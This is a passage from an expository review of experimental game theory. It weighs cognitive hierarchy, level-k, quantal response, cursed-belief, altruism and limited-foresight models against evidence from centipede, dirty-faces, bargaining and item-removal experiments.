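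Emotion does not explain the survey's results as a whole, though, since differences were not significantly more common in games likely to arouse emotions. Complexity explains them even less well. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which subjects planned for at most two situations, and none came from the 16 with three or more. Brandts and Charness draw this conclusion cautiously because the studies differ in many ways at once.

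One of the four clear differences does not fit the level-0 explanation well. Ryan Murphy and colleagues ran a real-time game similar to the centipede game, in which three people watched a payoff grow for up to 45 seconds and each wanted to be the one to stop it. Late in the sessions, groups cooperated more in live play than when they chose stopping times in advance. The level-0 explanation predicts the opposite, because a random player who might stop at any moment should stop sooner than one who picks a time at random. But the two treatments came from separate studies. Subjects had also played 30 or 60 rounds by then, so experience may have mattered more than their initial beliefs about their opponents.

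How a game is displayed also affects how people play it. Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994) showed people the same games as trees and as tables. In a simple two-stage game, one player had a safe option and the other could make a threat that he would regret carrying out. Subjects were much more likely to use or fear such threats when they saw a table. The effect weakened or vanished in more complicated games. Cooper and Van Huyck (2003) used games in which each player had two strategies. When subjects saw a tree, first movers shifted modestly towards the option that gave the other player a move, while second movers behaved as before. One interpretation is that some people like to give others a choice. With only two strategies each, there are no strategies to merge, so a cognitive hierarchy model predicts no shift. A good test of the level-0 explanation therefore has to keep the display constant.

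### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Rosemarie Nagel and Fang-Fang Tang (1998) were the first to run the centipede game with subjects choosing their plans in advance. Their game had 12 nodes, so each player had seven reduced strategies. Only 0.5 percent of outcomes matched the equilibrium, in which player 1 stops immediately. Random choice among the seven plans would have made player 1 stop there 14 percent of the time, so the subjects were avoiding early stops rather than just choosing carelessly. Nagel and Tang suspected that people might play the tree quite differently, but they did not run a treatment in which subjects moved node by node.

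Kawagoe and Takizawa found no difference between the tree and the table, but their subjects had played the game as a table a few minutes before playing it as a tree. *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games* (García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, 2020) avoided this problem by assigning different people to the two methods. In that study, 352 subjects played move by move and 151 chose plans in advance. All four games had six nodes, and the equilibrium in each was to stop at the first.

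Lin and Palfrey reanalyzed these data to test the strategy-reduction effect, which in most centipede games means earlier stopping on the tree:

| Game | DCH prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | earlier stopping on the tree | earlier on the tree |
| 2 | earlier stopping on the tree | earlier on the tree |
| 3 | no such effect | no difference |
| 4 | earlier stopping on the tree | earlier on the tree, marginally significant |

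Game 3 is the most useful of the four because, if planning in advance simply made people more patient, they would have stopped later there too. Lin and Palfrey had the data before they made the comparison, but their theorem had already predicted the direction of the effect.

Four games is a small sample, and other explanations fit the same pattern. The difference between methods is clearest in games 1 and 2, where the two players have similar incentives, unlike in games 3 and 4. Perhaps people who plan find it easier to see why an opponent would pass when his position resembles their own. Subjects with plans also chose from a shorter list of strategies, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of deciding in advance from the effect of the shorter list.

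### Two players with dirty faces

In the October 2025 version of *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, Lin ran the test on a game with hidden information. Two players each have a clean or a dirty face, and each sees the other's face but not her own. They hear an announcement that at least one face is dirty. In each period, both players simultaneously either wait or claim to have a dirty face. The game ends when somebody claims, or after five periods. A correct claim earns money, a wrong one costs more, and waiting pays nothing. Gains and losses shrink with every period.

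A player who sees a clean face knows that hers is dirty and should claim immediately. A player who sees a dirty face should wait one period. If her own face were clean, her opponent would have claimed at once, so when he waits she can conclude that hers is dirty too and claim in period 2. In the first experiment on this puzzle, which Roberto Weber published in 2001, half of the subjects failed to make this second inference.

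In DCH, she can never be certain, because a level-0 opponent might have waited by chance. How much she learns depends on how such an opponent chooses. In live play, he waits in period 1 half the time. If he picks a reduced plan at random, he has six to choose from (claim in one of the five periods, or never), so he waits in period 1 five times out of six. Suppose she is a level-2 player who starts with a probability of 2/3 that her face is dirty, and the average level is 1.27. Seeing him wait once raises this probability to 88 percent in live play and 83 percent with plans. A second wait raises it to 92 and 85 percent, respectively.

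Live play therefore gives her better evidence in period 2, but also more reason to wait for period 3. The net effect depends on how fast the payoffs shrink. With five periods, DCH predicts that live play makes her more willing to claim in period 2 if payoffs shrink by more than 20 percent per period, and less willing if they shrink by less.

#### Choosing the payoffs

To find payoffs that would reveal this difference, Lin first took an estimate of people's levels from a two-period version of the game that Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan had run with 42 subjects. The average level was 1.269. He then chose two diagnostic games in which level-2 players, about 23 percent of the population, should behave differently under the two methods. In one game they should claim in period 2 only in live play, and in the other only with plans. In four control games, no reasoning player should change her period-2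 choice between methods. DCH still predicts a small difference in those games, because a random player who reaches period 2 claims half the time in live play but only one time in five with plans.

The experiment had 118 students at the University of California, Irvine. Sixty played live and 58 chose plans. Each played 12 games with randomly drawn partners and saw the results after each one.

More than 80 percent of players who saw a clean face claimed immediately, both in live play and when they made plans. When players saw a dirty face and the game reached period 2, 60 percent claimed in live play, compared with 22 percent of those with plans. About 37 percent of the plans were never to claim, while only about 14 percent of live players would have waited to the end.

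The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people claimed in period 2 in live play. The reward ratio is the expected gain from claiming in period 1 after seeing a dirty face, divided by the expected loss.

| Payoffs kept each period | Reward ratio | Type of game | DCH prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 | diagnostic | 31 | 31 |
| 60% | 0.80 | control | 7 | 43 |
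| 80% | 0.45 | control | 5 | between 30 and 43 |
| 80% | 0.80 | control | 7 | between 30 and 43 |
| 95% | 0.45 | control | 3 | 30 |
| 95% | 0.80 | diagnostic | −19 | 43 |

The close match in the first row is less impressive given the other rows. People claimed 30 to 43 points more often in live play whatever the payoffs, so something missing from DCH seems to affect every game. In the last row, the prediction has the wrong sign. It is sensitive to the estimated average level, since level-2 players wait in live play there only if the average is below about 1.31, barely above the estimate. But a slightly higher average would only have made the prediction a small positive number, still far below 43.

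#### Which model fits best?

Lin also compared DCH with models that relax other parts of equilibrium theory. One is the agent quantal response equilibrium, and another adds "cursed" beliefs, meaning that players underestimate how much an opponent's actions depend on what that opponent knows. The table gives the log-likelihoods.

| Model | Live play | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| DCH | −671.8 | −1100.8 |
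| DCH with mistakes | −634.7 | −1100.8 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | −648.4 | −1211.1 |
| Quantal response with cursed beliefs | −648.4 | −1167.7 |

DCH with mistakes fits live play best, and it fits plans as well as any other model. Lin concludes from this that the two methods differ mainly because people have wrong beliefs about how others reason. Without mistakes, though, DCH fits live play worse than either equilibrium model.

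The estimates also raise doubts. For plans, the best-fitting model has an average level of only 0.39, which would put 68 percent of people at level 0. If that were true, only about 44 percent of those who saw a clean face would have claimed immediately, but more than 80 percent did, and this is the easiest decision in the game. In live play, the estimated average level is 0.28 if the model doesn't allow for mistakes and 1.31 if it does.

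Some details support the model's account of random players. No reasoning player who sees a clean face would wait, so DCH treats anyone who does as level 0. It predicts that these players will claim in period 2 half the time in live play and 20 percent of the time with plans. The actual figures were 44 and 25 percent, though from few observations. Response times also fit the model's view that never claiming is a simple rule for level-1 players who see a dirty face. Subjects took about 14 seconds to choose never to claim and 23 seconds to choose to claim in period 5.

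Another likely cause is that people find it hard to reason about events they have to imagine. In live play, a subject sees her opponent wait and only has to ask why, whereas with a plan she has to imagine him waiting and work out what that would mean. The cursed-belief estimates fit this explanation. With plans, the best-fitting value describes players who ignore the link between an opponent's choice and what he saw, while in live play the estimate is close to zero. Lin's two treatments cannot separate this difficulty from the effect of a shorter list of options.

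### What full plans can separate

Hu and colleagues added the treatment that can. They recruited 192 people at the California Institute of Technology and at Irvine, who played six centipede games with six nodes each, in three ways:

- live, move by move;
- with a reduced plan, choosing one of four stopping points (including never);
- with a full plan, choosing stop or pass at all three of their nodes.

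The same drawing of the tree appeared on the screen each time, so presentation cannot explain a difference.

Full and reduced plans are alike in most respects. Subjects make both in advance, without seeing an opponent's move. If calm or the need to imagine events makes people stop later, it should do so under both kinds of plan. Chen, in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, raises another possible cause that should also affect both: a choice at one information set can change how much a person values the outcomes at another. If complexity is the cause, people should behave differently under full plans, because these require the most decisions.

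The level-0 explanation instead predicts the same results in live play and with full plans, because random players behave alike in both. It also predicts that games with reduced plans will end later.

Games ended on average at node 3.86 in live play, 3.86 with full plans and 4.00 with reduced plans. The reduced-plan average differs significantly from both live play (p = 0.044) and full plans (p = 0.025). To compare the treatments, Hu and colleagues matched the plans of the same two people who had met in live play, which gave 576 games per treatment. They counted a game that nobody stopped as ending at node 7.

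These gaps amount to about one seventh of a node, or 7 percent of a standard deviation. The 576 games come from only 192 people, so p-values this close to 0.05 are not strong evidence on their own. Everybody played live after the two rounds of planning, so practice could have affected the comparison with live play. Practice is less of a concern when comparing the two kinds of plan, because half of the sessions began with each.

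#### Six games, one at a time

The individual games support the level-0 explanation less well. Using the average level of 1.25 from their pilot, Hu and colleagues chose two games from each of three families of centipede game, one where DCH predicted a large effect and one where it predicted a small one. The families are linear, exponential (each pass doubles the pot) and constant (the pot stays the same size). The predicted effect in the table is the largest gap, at any node, between the share of games predicted to have ended by then in live play and the share with reduced plans.

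| Game | Predicted effect | Reduced plans against live play | Reduced against full plans | Full plans against live play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, small | 13 points | no difference | reduced later (p = 0.005) | no difference |
| Linear, large | 25 points | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Exponential, small | 19 points | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Exponential, large | 25 points | no difference | no difference | no difference |
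| Constant, small | 7 points | reduced later (p = 0.022) | no difference | full later (p = 0.001) |
| Constant, large | 46 points | reduced later (p = 0.005) | no difference | no difference |

The theory predicts that games end later with reduced plans than with either live play or full plans. No single game shows both differences at a significant level, but none ends significantly earlier with reduced plans, which would have directly contradicted the theory.

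DCH predicted the wrong effect sizes. Reduced plans delayed the end of the game by 0.12 nodes on average in the three large-effect games and by 0.17 in the other three. DCH implies an average delay of at least 0.32 nodes in the large-effect games, so the actual delay was little more than a third of the predicted minimum. This minimum follows because the difference between two average end nodes is the sum of the gaps at every node. These gaps should all have the same sign, so their sum must be at least as big as the largest gap.

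The small constant game gives the best evidence for a cause other than merged strategies. Full and reduced plans gave similar results there, and games ended later under both than in live play, as one would expect if deciding in advance matters. The reason could be emotion or ordinary mistakes. When a player plans ahead, a mistake at her last node seems to cost little, because the game will probably never get there. Once she has reached that node, she faces the whole loss. If people make costly mistakes less often, they will pass at late nodes more often in plans than in live play, whether the plans are full or reduced.

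Hu and colleagues therefore added such mistakes to DCH, which improved the log-likelihood for all the data from −4,270 to −3,927. A quantal response equilibrium reached −3,986, also much better than DCH alone. Fitted to the pilot data, DCH with mistakes predicted the largest effects in the small linear game and the large constant game, and the effects were larger there than in the other four games. This is encouraging, but they turned to this version only after the original predictions had failed.

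The full-plan treatment is therefore evidence against calm, complexity or imagined events as the main reason for later stopping across the six games. It does not show that people were thinking about random (level-0) opponents, because a subject who is herself confused will also stop early more often when she fills in three stop-or-pass boxes than when she picks one of four stopping points.

Battigalli treats the result as support for the cognitive hierarchy model and suggests two further experiments. One would make full plans easier by asking subjects for their choice at the last node first and working back to the first node. This might make the comparison with live play fairer, but it could also teach subjects backward induction. The other would use an equi-reducible game with several moves per player, for which a cognitive hierarchy predicts no difference between live play and reduced plans.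 If people still behaved differently, the cause would have to be planning ahead, or mistakes that depend on it.

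## Do rival models explain the same behaviour?

People who pass in a centipede game may be reasoning only a few steps, as in level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. They may also be making mistakes, trying to raise the total payoff, or not looking far enough ahead. Each explanation has its own model, and several of these models predict similar play in centipede games, so the most useful evidence comes from games where their predictions differ.

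### Mistakes at every node

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, developed the agent quantal response equilibrium that Kawagoe and Takizawa compared with level-k. Its players may err at any node, as Kawagoe and Takizawa's level-k players do, but they have correct beliefs and know how often everyone will err, including themselves later on. In the usual version, the formula for mistakes is also the same, with λ in place of η as the measure of how closely players attend to payoffs. If λ is zero, they toss a coin at each node. In the four-node centipede game, working back from node 4 gives these chances of passing:

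| λ | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 69% | 38% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 83% | 24% | 8% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With λ = 10, player 2 rarely errs at node 4, yet almost everyone passes at node 1. A small chance of a mistake at node 4 reduces the expected loss from passing at node 3, which makes passing at the earlier nodes attractive. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the model could explain behaviour in their 1992 centipede experiment that they had previously attributed to altruism.

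As in DCH, every move has positive probability, but players interpret unexpected moves differently than in DCH. If everyone has the same λ, player 2 learns nothing from a pass at node 1 about what player 1 will do at node 3, whereas in DCH he revises his estimate of her level.

The model also predicts that people will play a game tree differently from its table even when there are no strategies to merge, because a bad move loses less in expectation when it is part of a plan, since play may never reach it, than when it is made in live play. McKelvey and Palfrey report that this matches some of the results of Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson on threats. A cognitive hierarchy model with exact best replies predicts no difference in those games.

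### Players who value the total

Another explanation is that some players care about what the other player gets. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, analyze this for the four-move game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment, with all payoffs multiplied by ten. Some player 1s are altruists who value the sum of both payoffs and always pass. The rest are selfish but may pass, hoping player 2 will take them for altruists.

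At node 2, player 2 can stop for 8. If he passes, he gets 4 if player 1 stops next, or 32 if she passes again and he then stops. He should therefore pass if he thinks the chance that she is an altruist is above 1/7. If 5 percent of player 1s are altruists, in equilibrium the selfish ones pass at node 1 with probability 32 percent, so a pass raises his belief that she is an altruist to exactly 1/7. He treats a pass as evidence of generosity here, whereas in DCH he treats it as evidence about how far she reasons.

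To fit the experiment, the altruist model must also allow for mistakes or wrong beliefs. With 5 percent altruists, 65 percent of games should end at node 1, but only 6 to 8 percent did. If more than one in seven player 1s were altruists, player 2 would never stop at node 2, but 31 to 43 percent of games ended there.

In *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, Wang (2015) found more direct evidence that people care about the players' combined payoff. Sixty students played a three-move game in which this total grew with each pass, and another 60 played a version in which it stayed the same. Both groups also stated what they expected their opponents to do. Subjects were less likely to choose the move that maximized their own money, given their stated beliefs, when the total could grow. Level models cannot explain this difference, because players above level 0 always choose the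 best reply to their beliefs.

García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games*, used many different centipede games to separate the proposed explanations for how people play at first. No single model could explain the departures from equilibrium. Level-k and quantal response together explained most of them, each for different people, while models based on preferences played a negligible role. Wang's subjects played 15 rounds, so the two studies may partly describe play at different stages of experience.

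### Missing what a move reveals

Fong and colleagues' own model, the **cursed sequential equilibrium**, formalizes the cursed beliefs that Lin tested in the dirty-faces game. It takes its name from the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay because they neglect what other people's bids reveal. Players choose best replies, and a parameter χ between 0 and 1 measures how far they neglect the link between an opponent's move and his private information. After each move,

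new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × the belief that Bayes' rule would give.

A player with χ above zero therefore never rules out a possibility she considered at the start, even after a move that should be impossible. A DCH player, by contrast, permanently rules out any level that would not have made an observed move.

In the centipede game with 5 percent altruists, raising χ from 0 to 0.5 lowers a selfish player 1's chance of passing at node 1 from 32 to 17 percent. Player 2 infers too little about altruism from a pass, so selfish players must pass less often for a pass to convince him. Above χ = 0.9, they never pass. Real players pass far more often than the standard equilibrium predicts, so cursed beliefs move the prediction in the wrong direction. In an ordinary centipede game, where everyone knows the payoffs, cursed beliefs have no effect.

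In a related model, Shani Cohen and Shengwu Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, players underestimate how much an opponent's future moves depend on what has happened so far in the game. The model can therefore change predictions even without private information, according to *A Note on Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023).

Cursed beliefs do better in two signaling games that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt ran in 1993. A sender with one of two equally likely types chooses message I or S. A receiver who sees only the message then chooses one of three actions. A receiver who learns nothing from the message should choose action C. If he does, a sender of the first type earns 45 from I and 30 from S in the first game, and the reverse in the second. In the later rounds, 97 percent of these senders chose I in the first game and all of them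 chose S in the second. Standard equilibrium theory allows the same two outcomes in both games, so it does not explain the switch.

Fong and colleagues explain this behaviour by highly cursed receivers, with χ above 2/3. But a level-1 receiver also chooses C, because he thinks the sender picks messages at random, and a level-2 sender who expects C makes the same switch. McKelvey and Palfrey report that quantal response also predicts the patterns in these data. Neither highly cursed receivers nor level-2 senders explain why about 45 percent of senders of the other type chose I in both games, since S would have paid them more against C.

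### Do people look at the later stages?

All of these models assume that players consider the whole game tree. Even a level-1 player needs every later payoff to calculate the value of passing against random opponents. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people examine those payoffs.

Two players had up to three rounds to divide a sum that started at $5 and halved after each rejection, and they took turns making offers. The first player makes the offer in the last round and can keep nearly all of the remaining $1.25. The second player must therefore offer $1.25 in the second round, which leaves $1.25 for the second player, so an opening offer of $1.25 is enough. The average opening offer was $2.11.

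A computerized display showed the amounts and recorded what subjects looked at. Subjects did not look at the later amounts in the order or for the length of time that backward induction requires. Some subjects played against robots that they knew would follow backward induction. Johnson and colleagues report that these subjects still offered $1.84, and that they offered $1.22 after a lesson in backward induction.

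Low expectations of the opponent's reasoning cannot explain an offer of $1.84 to a robot that reasons perfectly. Such expectations and fairness towards people should matter only against humans, so together they explain at most about a third of the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and $1.25. Johnson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to limited computation.

### Seeing only part of the tree

*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) models players who each see only a certain number of stages beyond their current move and are uncertain how far their opponents see. In the paper's applications, a player values a point beyond her horizon at the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs that could still follow. New stages come into view as the game continues, so she may change her plan even if her opponent does exactly what she expected. She also updates her beliefs about his foresight as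 he moves.

In the four-node centipede game, a player 1 who sees only her own move passes at node 1 because stopping gives her 1 and she values passing at 2.375, the midpoint between 0.75 and 4. She passes again at node 3, where stopping gives her 2.5 and she values passing at 3.125. A level-1 player 1 also passes at both nodes. If players assume that their opponents understand whatever part of the tree the players themselves can see, those who see zero, one, two or three stages ahead make the same choices as levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 in backward level-k, so choices in this game cannot distinguish the two models.

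Another drawback of centipede games is that people may pass because they expect the other player either to make a mistake or to be generous. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that people played differently against chess experts than against students, but either expectation could explain the difference. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) call the game "ill-suited" for testing backward induction.

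### Exploiting a weak opponent

In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) used a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last one loses. The second mover can always win by removing four minus the number the first mover has just removed. Before play, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and the computer carries out one of the two choices at random. Winning earns a first mover 500 points but a second mover only 200, and losing earns either player 50. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent will make a mistake is above 1/3.

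In the first experiment, 74 of the 154 students practiced for 12 rounds against one another. The share who wanted to go first fell from 78.4 percent at the start of practice to 2.7 percent by the end. They then played eight rounds in a group that included the other 80 students, who were beginners, and Rampal told everyone whether each opponent was experienced. In the first four of these rounds, experienced players chose to go first significantly more often against beginners. They won all 15 games in which a mistake by the second mover gave them the chance, so they were not going first out of kindness.

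Instead of this information, experienced players in the second experiment saw how their next opponent had done against a computer that never made mistakes. The 102 subjects played a 13-item version, and before each game they played a similar one against the computer. In the mixed rounds, experienced players were significantly more likely to go first against someone who had just lost to the computer.

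Quantal response with a shared λ cannot explain this, because players in that model learn nothing about an opponent from his earlier mistakes. DCH can explain it if each person's level is the same in both games. Every player above level 0 chooses to go second against the computer and wins, so only a level-0 player loses, and he will almost certainly make another mistake.

The timing of mistakes fits DCH less well. In the 13-item game, players in winning positions made a mistake 21 percent of the time with 10 to 12 items left, 5 percent with 6 to 8 left and 0.8 percent with 2 to 4 left. A level-0 player would make a mistake at least half the time at each stage. A player with limited foresight makes mistakes early but plays perfectly once she can see the end.

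Rampal then compared how well the models fit the rounds that mixed experienced players and beginners, using only the first three of these in Experiment 1. Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better:

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | −924.3 | −944.2 |
| Level-k without level-0 players | −947.1 | −1111.9 |
| Level-k with level-0 players | −941.2 | −969.9 |
| Quantal response | −949.1 | −1488.8 |

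Limited foresight fits best in both experiments, but in the first its lead over quantal response nearly disappears after a penalty for extra parameters. The limited foresight model has 11 estimated parameters there, and quantal response has two. The Bayesian information criterion, a common way to penalise extra parameters, subtracts about 2.7 log-likelihood units for each one in a sample of this size. The nine extra parameters therefore reduce the lead by 24.5 units, from 24.8. In the second experiment, the lead over level-k with level-0 players is not quite significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.079). No model that Rampal tested explains why players with five items left, a losing position, removed just one item in more than half of cases.

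### Levels that change with the opponent and the stakes

Rampal's level-k estimates put 31 percent of experienced players at level 1 when they faced beginners but only 5 percent when they faced one another. The experienced players still knew how to play, but they went first against beginners because they expected mistakes. Fitting a model only to their choices makes this look like shallower reasoning.

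Other experiments find similar shifts. Marina Agranov and colleagues (2012) changed what players in a guessing game believed about their opponents' sophistication, and the players' guesses changed. Larbi Alaoui, Katharina Janezic and Antonio Penta (2020) used a tutorial to help separate people's own understanding from their beliefs about their opponents' understanding. Fong (2025) summarizes a study in which people who played against robots instead of humans showed higher levels of rationality, which were fairly stable across games. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, when trained bargainers met untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11.

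Incentives also affect how far people reason in Alaoui and Penta's (2016) model. As Lin and Palfrey describe it, a player weighs the benefit of another step of reasoning against the effort it takes, so higher stakes can lead to deeper reasoning but do not guarantee it. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) documents such failures in more than 40 years of the television game show *The Price Is Right*.

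A player's level may therefore change during a game. In a centipede game where the pot doubles with every pass, she might think harder at node 5 than at node 1. Strong level-k and DCH let her revise her beliefs about her opponent, but they keep her own level fixed and assume that his is fixed too. That assumption matters most when she uses his early moves to predict his later ones. In Rampal's game, players almost never erred in the last few moves, so someone who saw an early mistake and expected random play to the end would have been badly wrong.

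### What can a better fit show?

A comparison of log-likelihoods tests a theory of reasoning together with its assumptions about level-0 players and mistakes, and those assumptions can affect the fit more than the theory does. In Rampal's second experiment, adding level-0 players improved the log-likelihood of the level-k model by 142, while the remaining gap between level-k and limited foresight was 26.

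The choice of games also matters. In Kawagoe and Takizawa's study, level-k's clear lead disappeared when the pie was constant. Their comparison, Rampal's and the dirty-faces comparison in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* each favoured the model its researchers had set out to develop or apply. García-Pola and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing many games for which the explanations make different predictions and by allowing different people to follow different models.

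Finding behaviour that a model cannot produce with any parameter values is more informative than ranking models by fit. Quantal response with a shared λ cannot produce a reaction to a stranger's earlier defeat. Cursed beliefs about private information cannot explain passing when everyone knows the payoffs, and altruism cannot explain why experienced players exploit beginners in a game with one winner. Level-0 players who choose at random cannot explain why mistakes disappear near the end. Each failure rules out one explanation for one kind of behaviour, but it may still be right for other people or other games.

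Researchers can also test a model beyond its fit by using parameters estimated elsewhere to predict play in a new game. Hu and colleagues did this with their pilot estimate of the average level and found that DCH predicted the wrong effect sizes. The error would have been easier to miss if they had estimated the average level from the same games.
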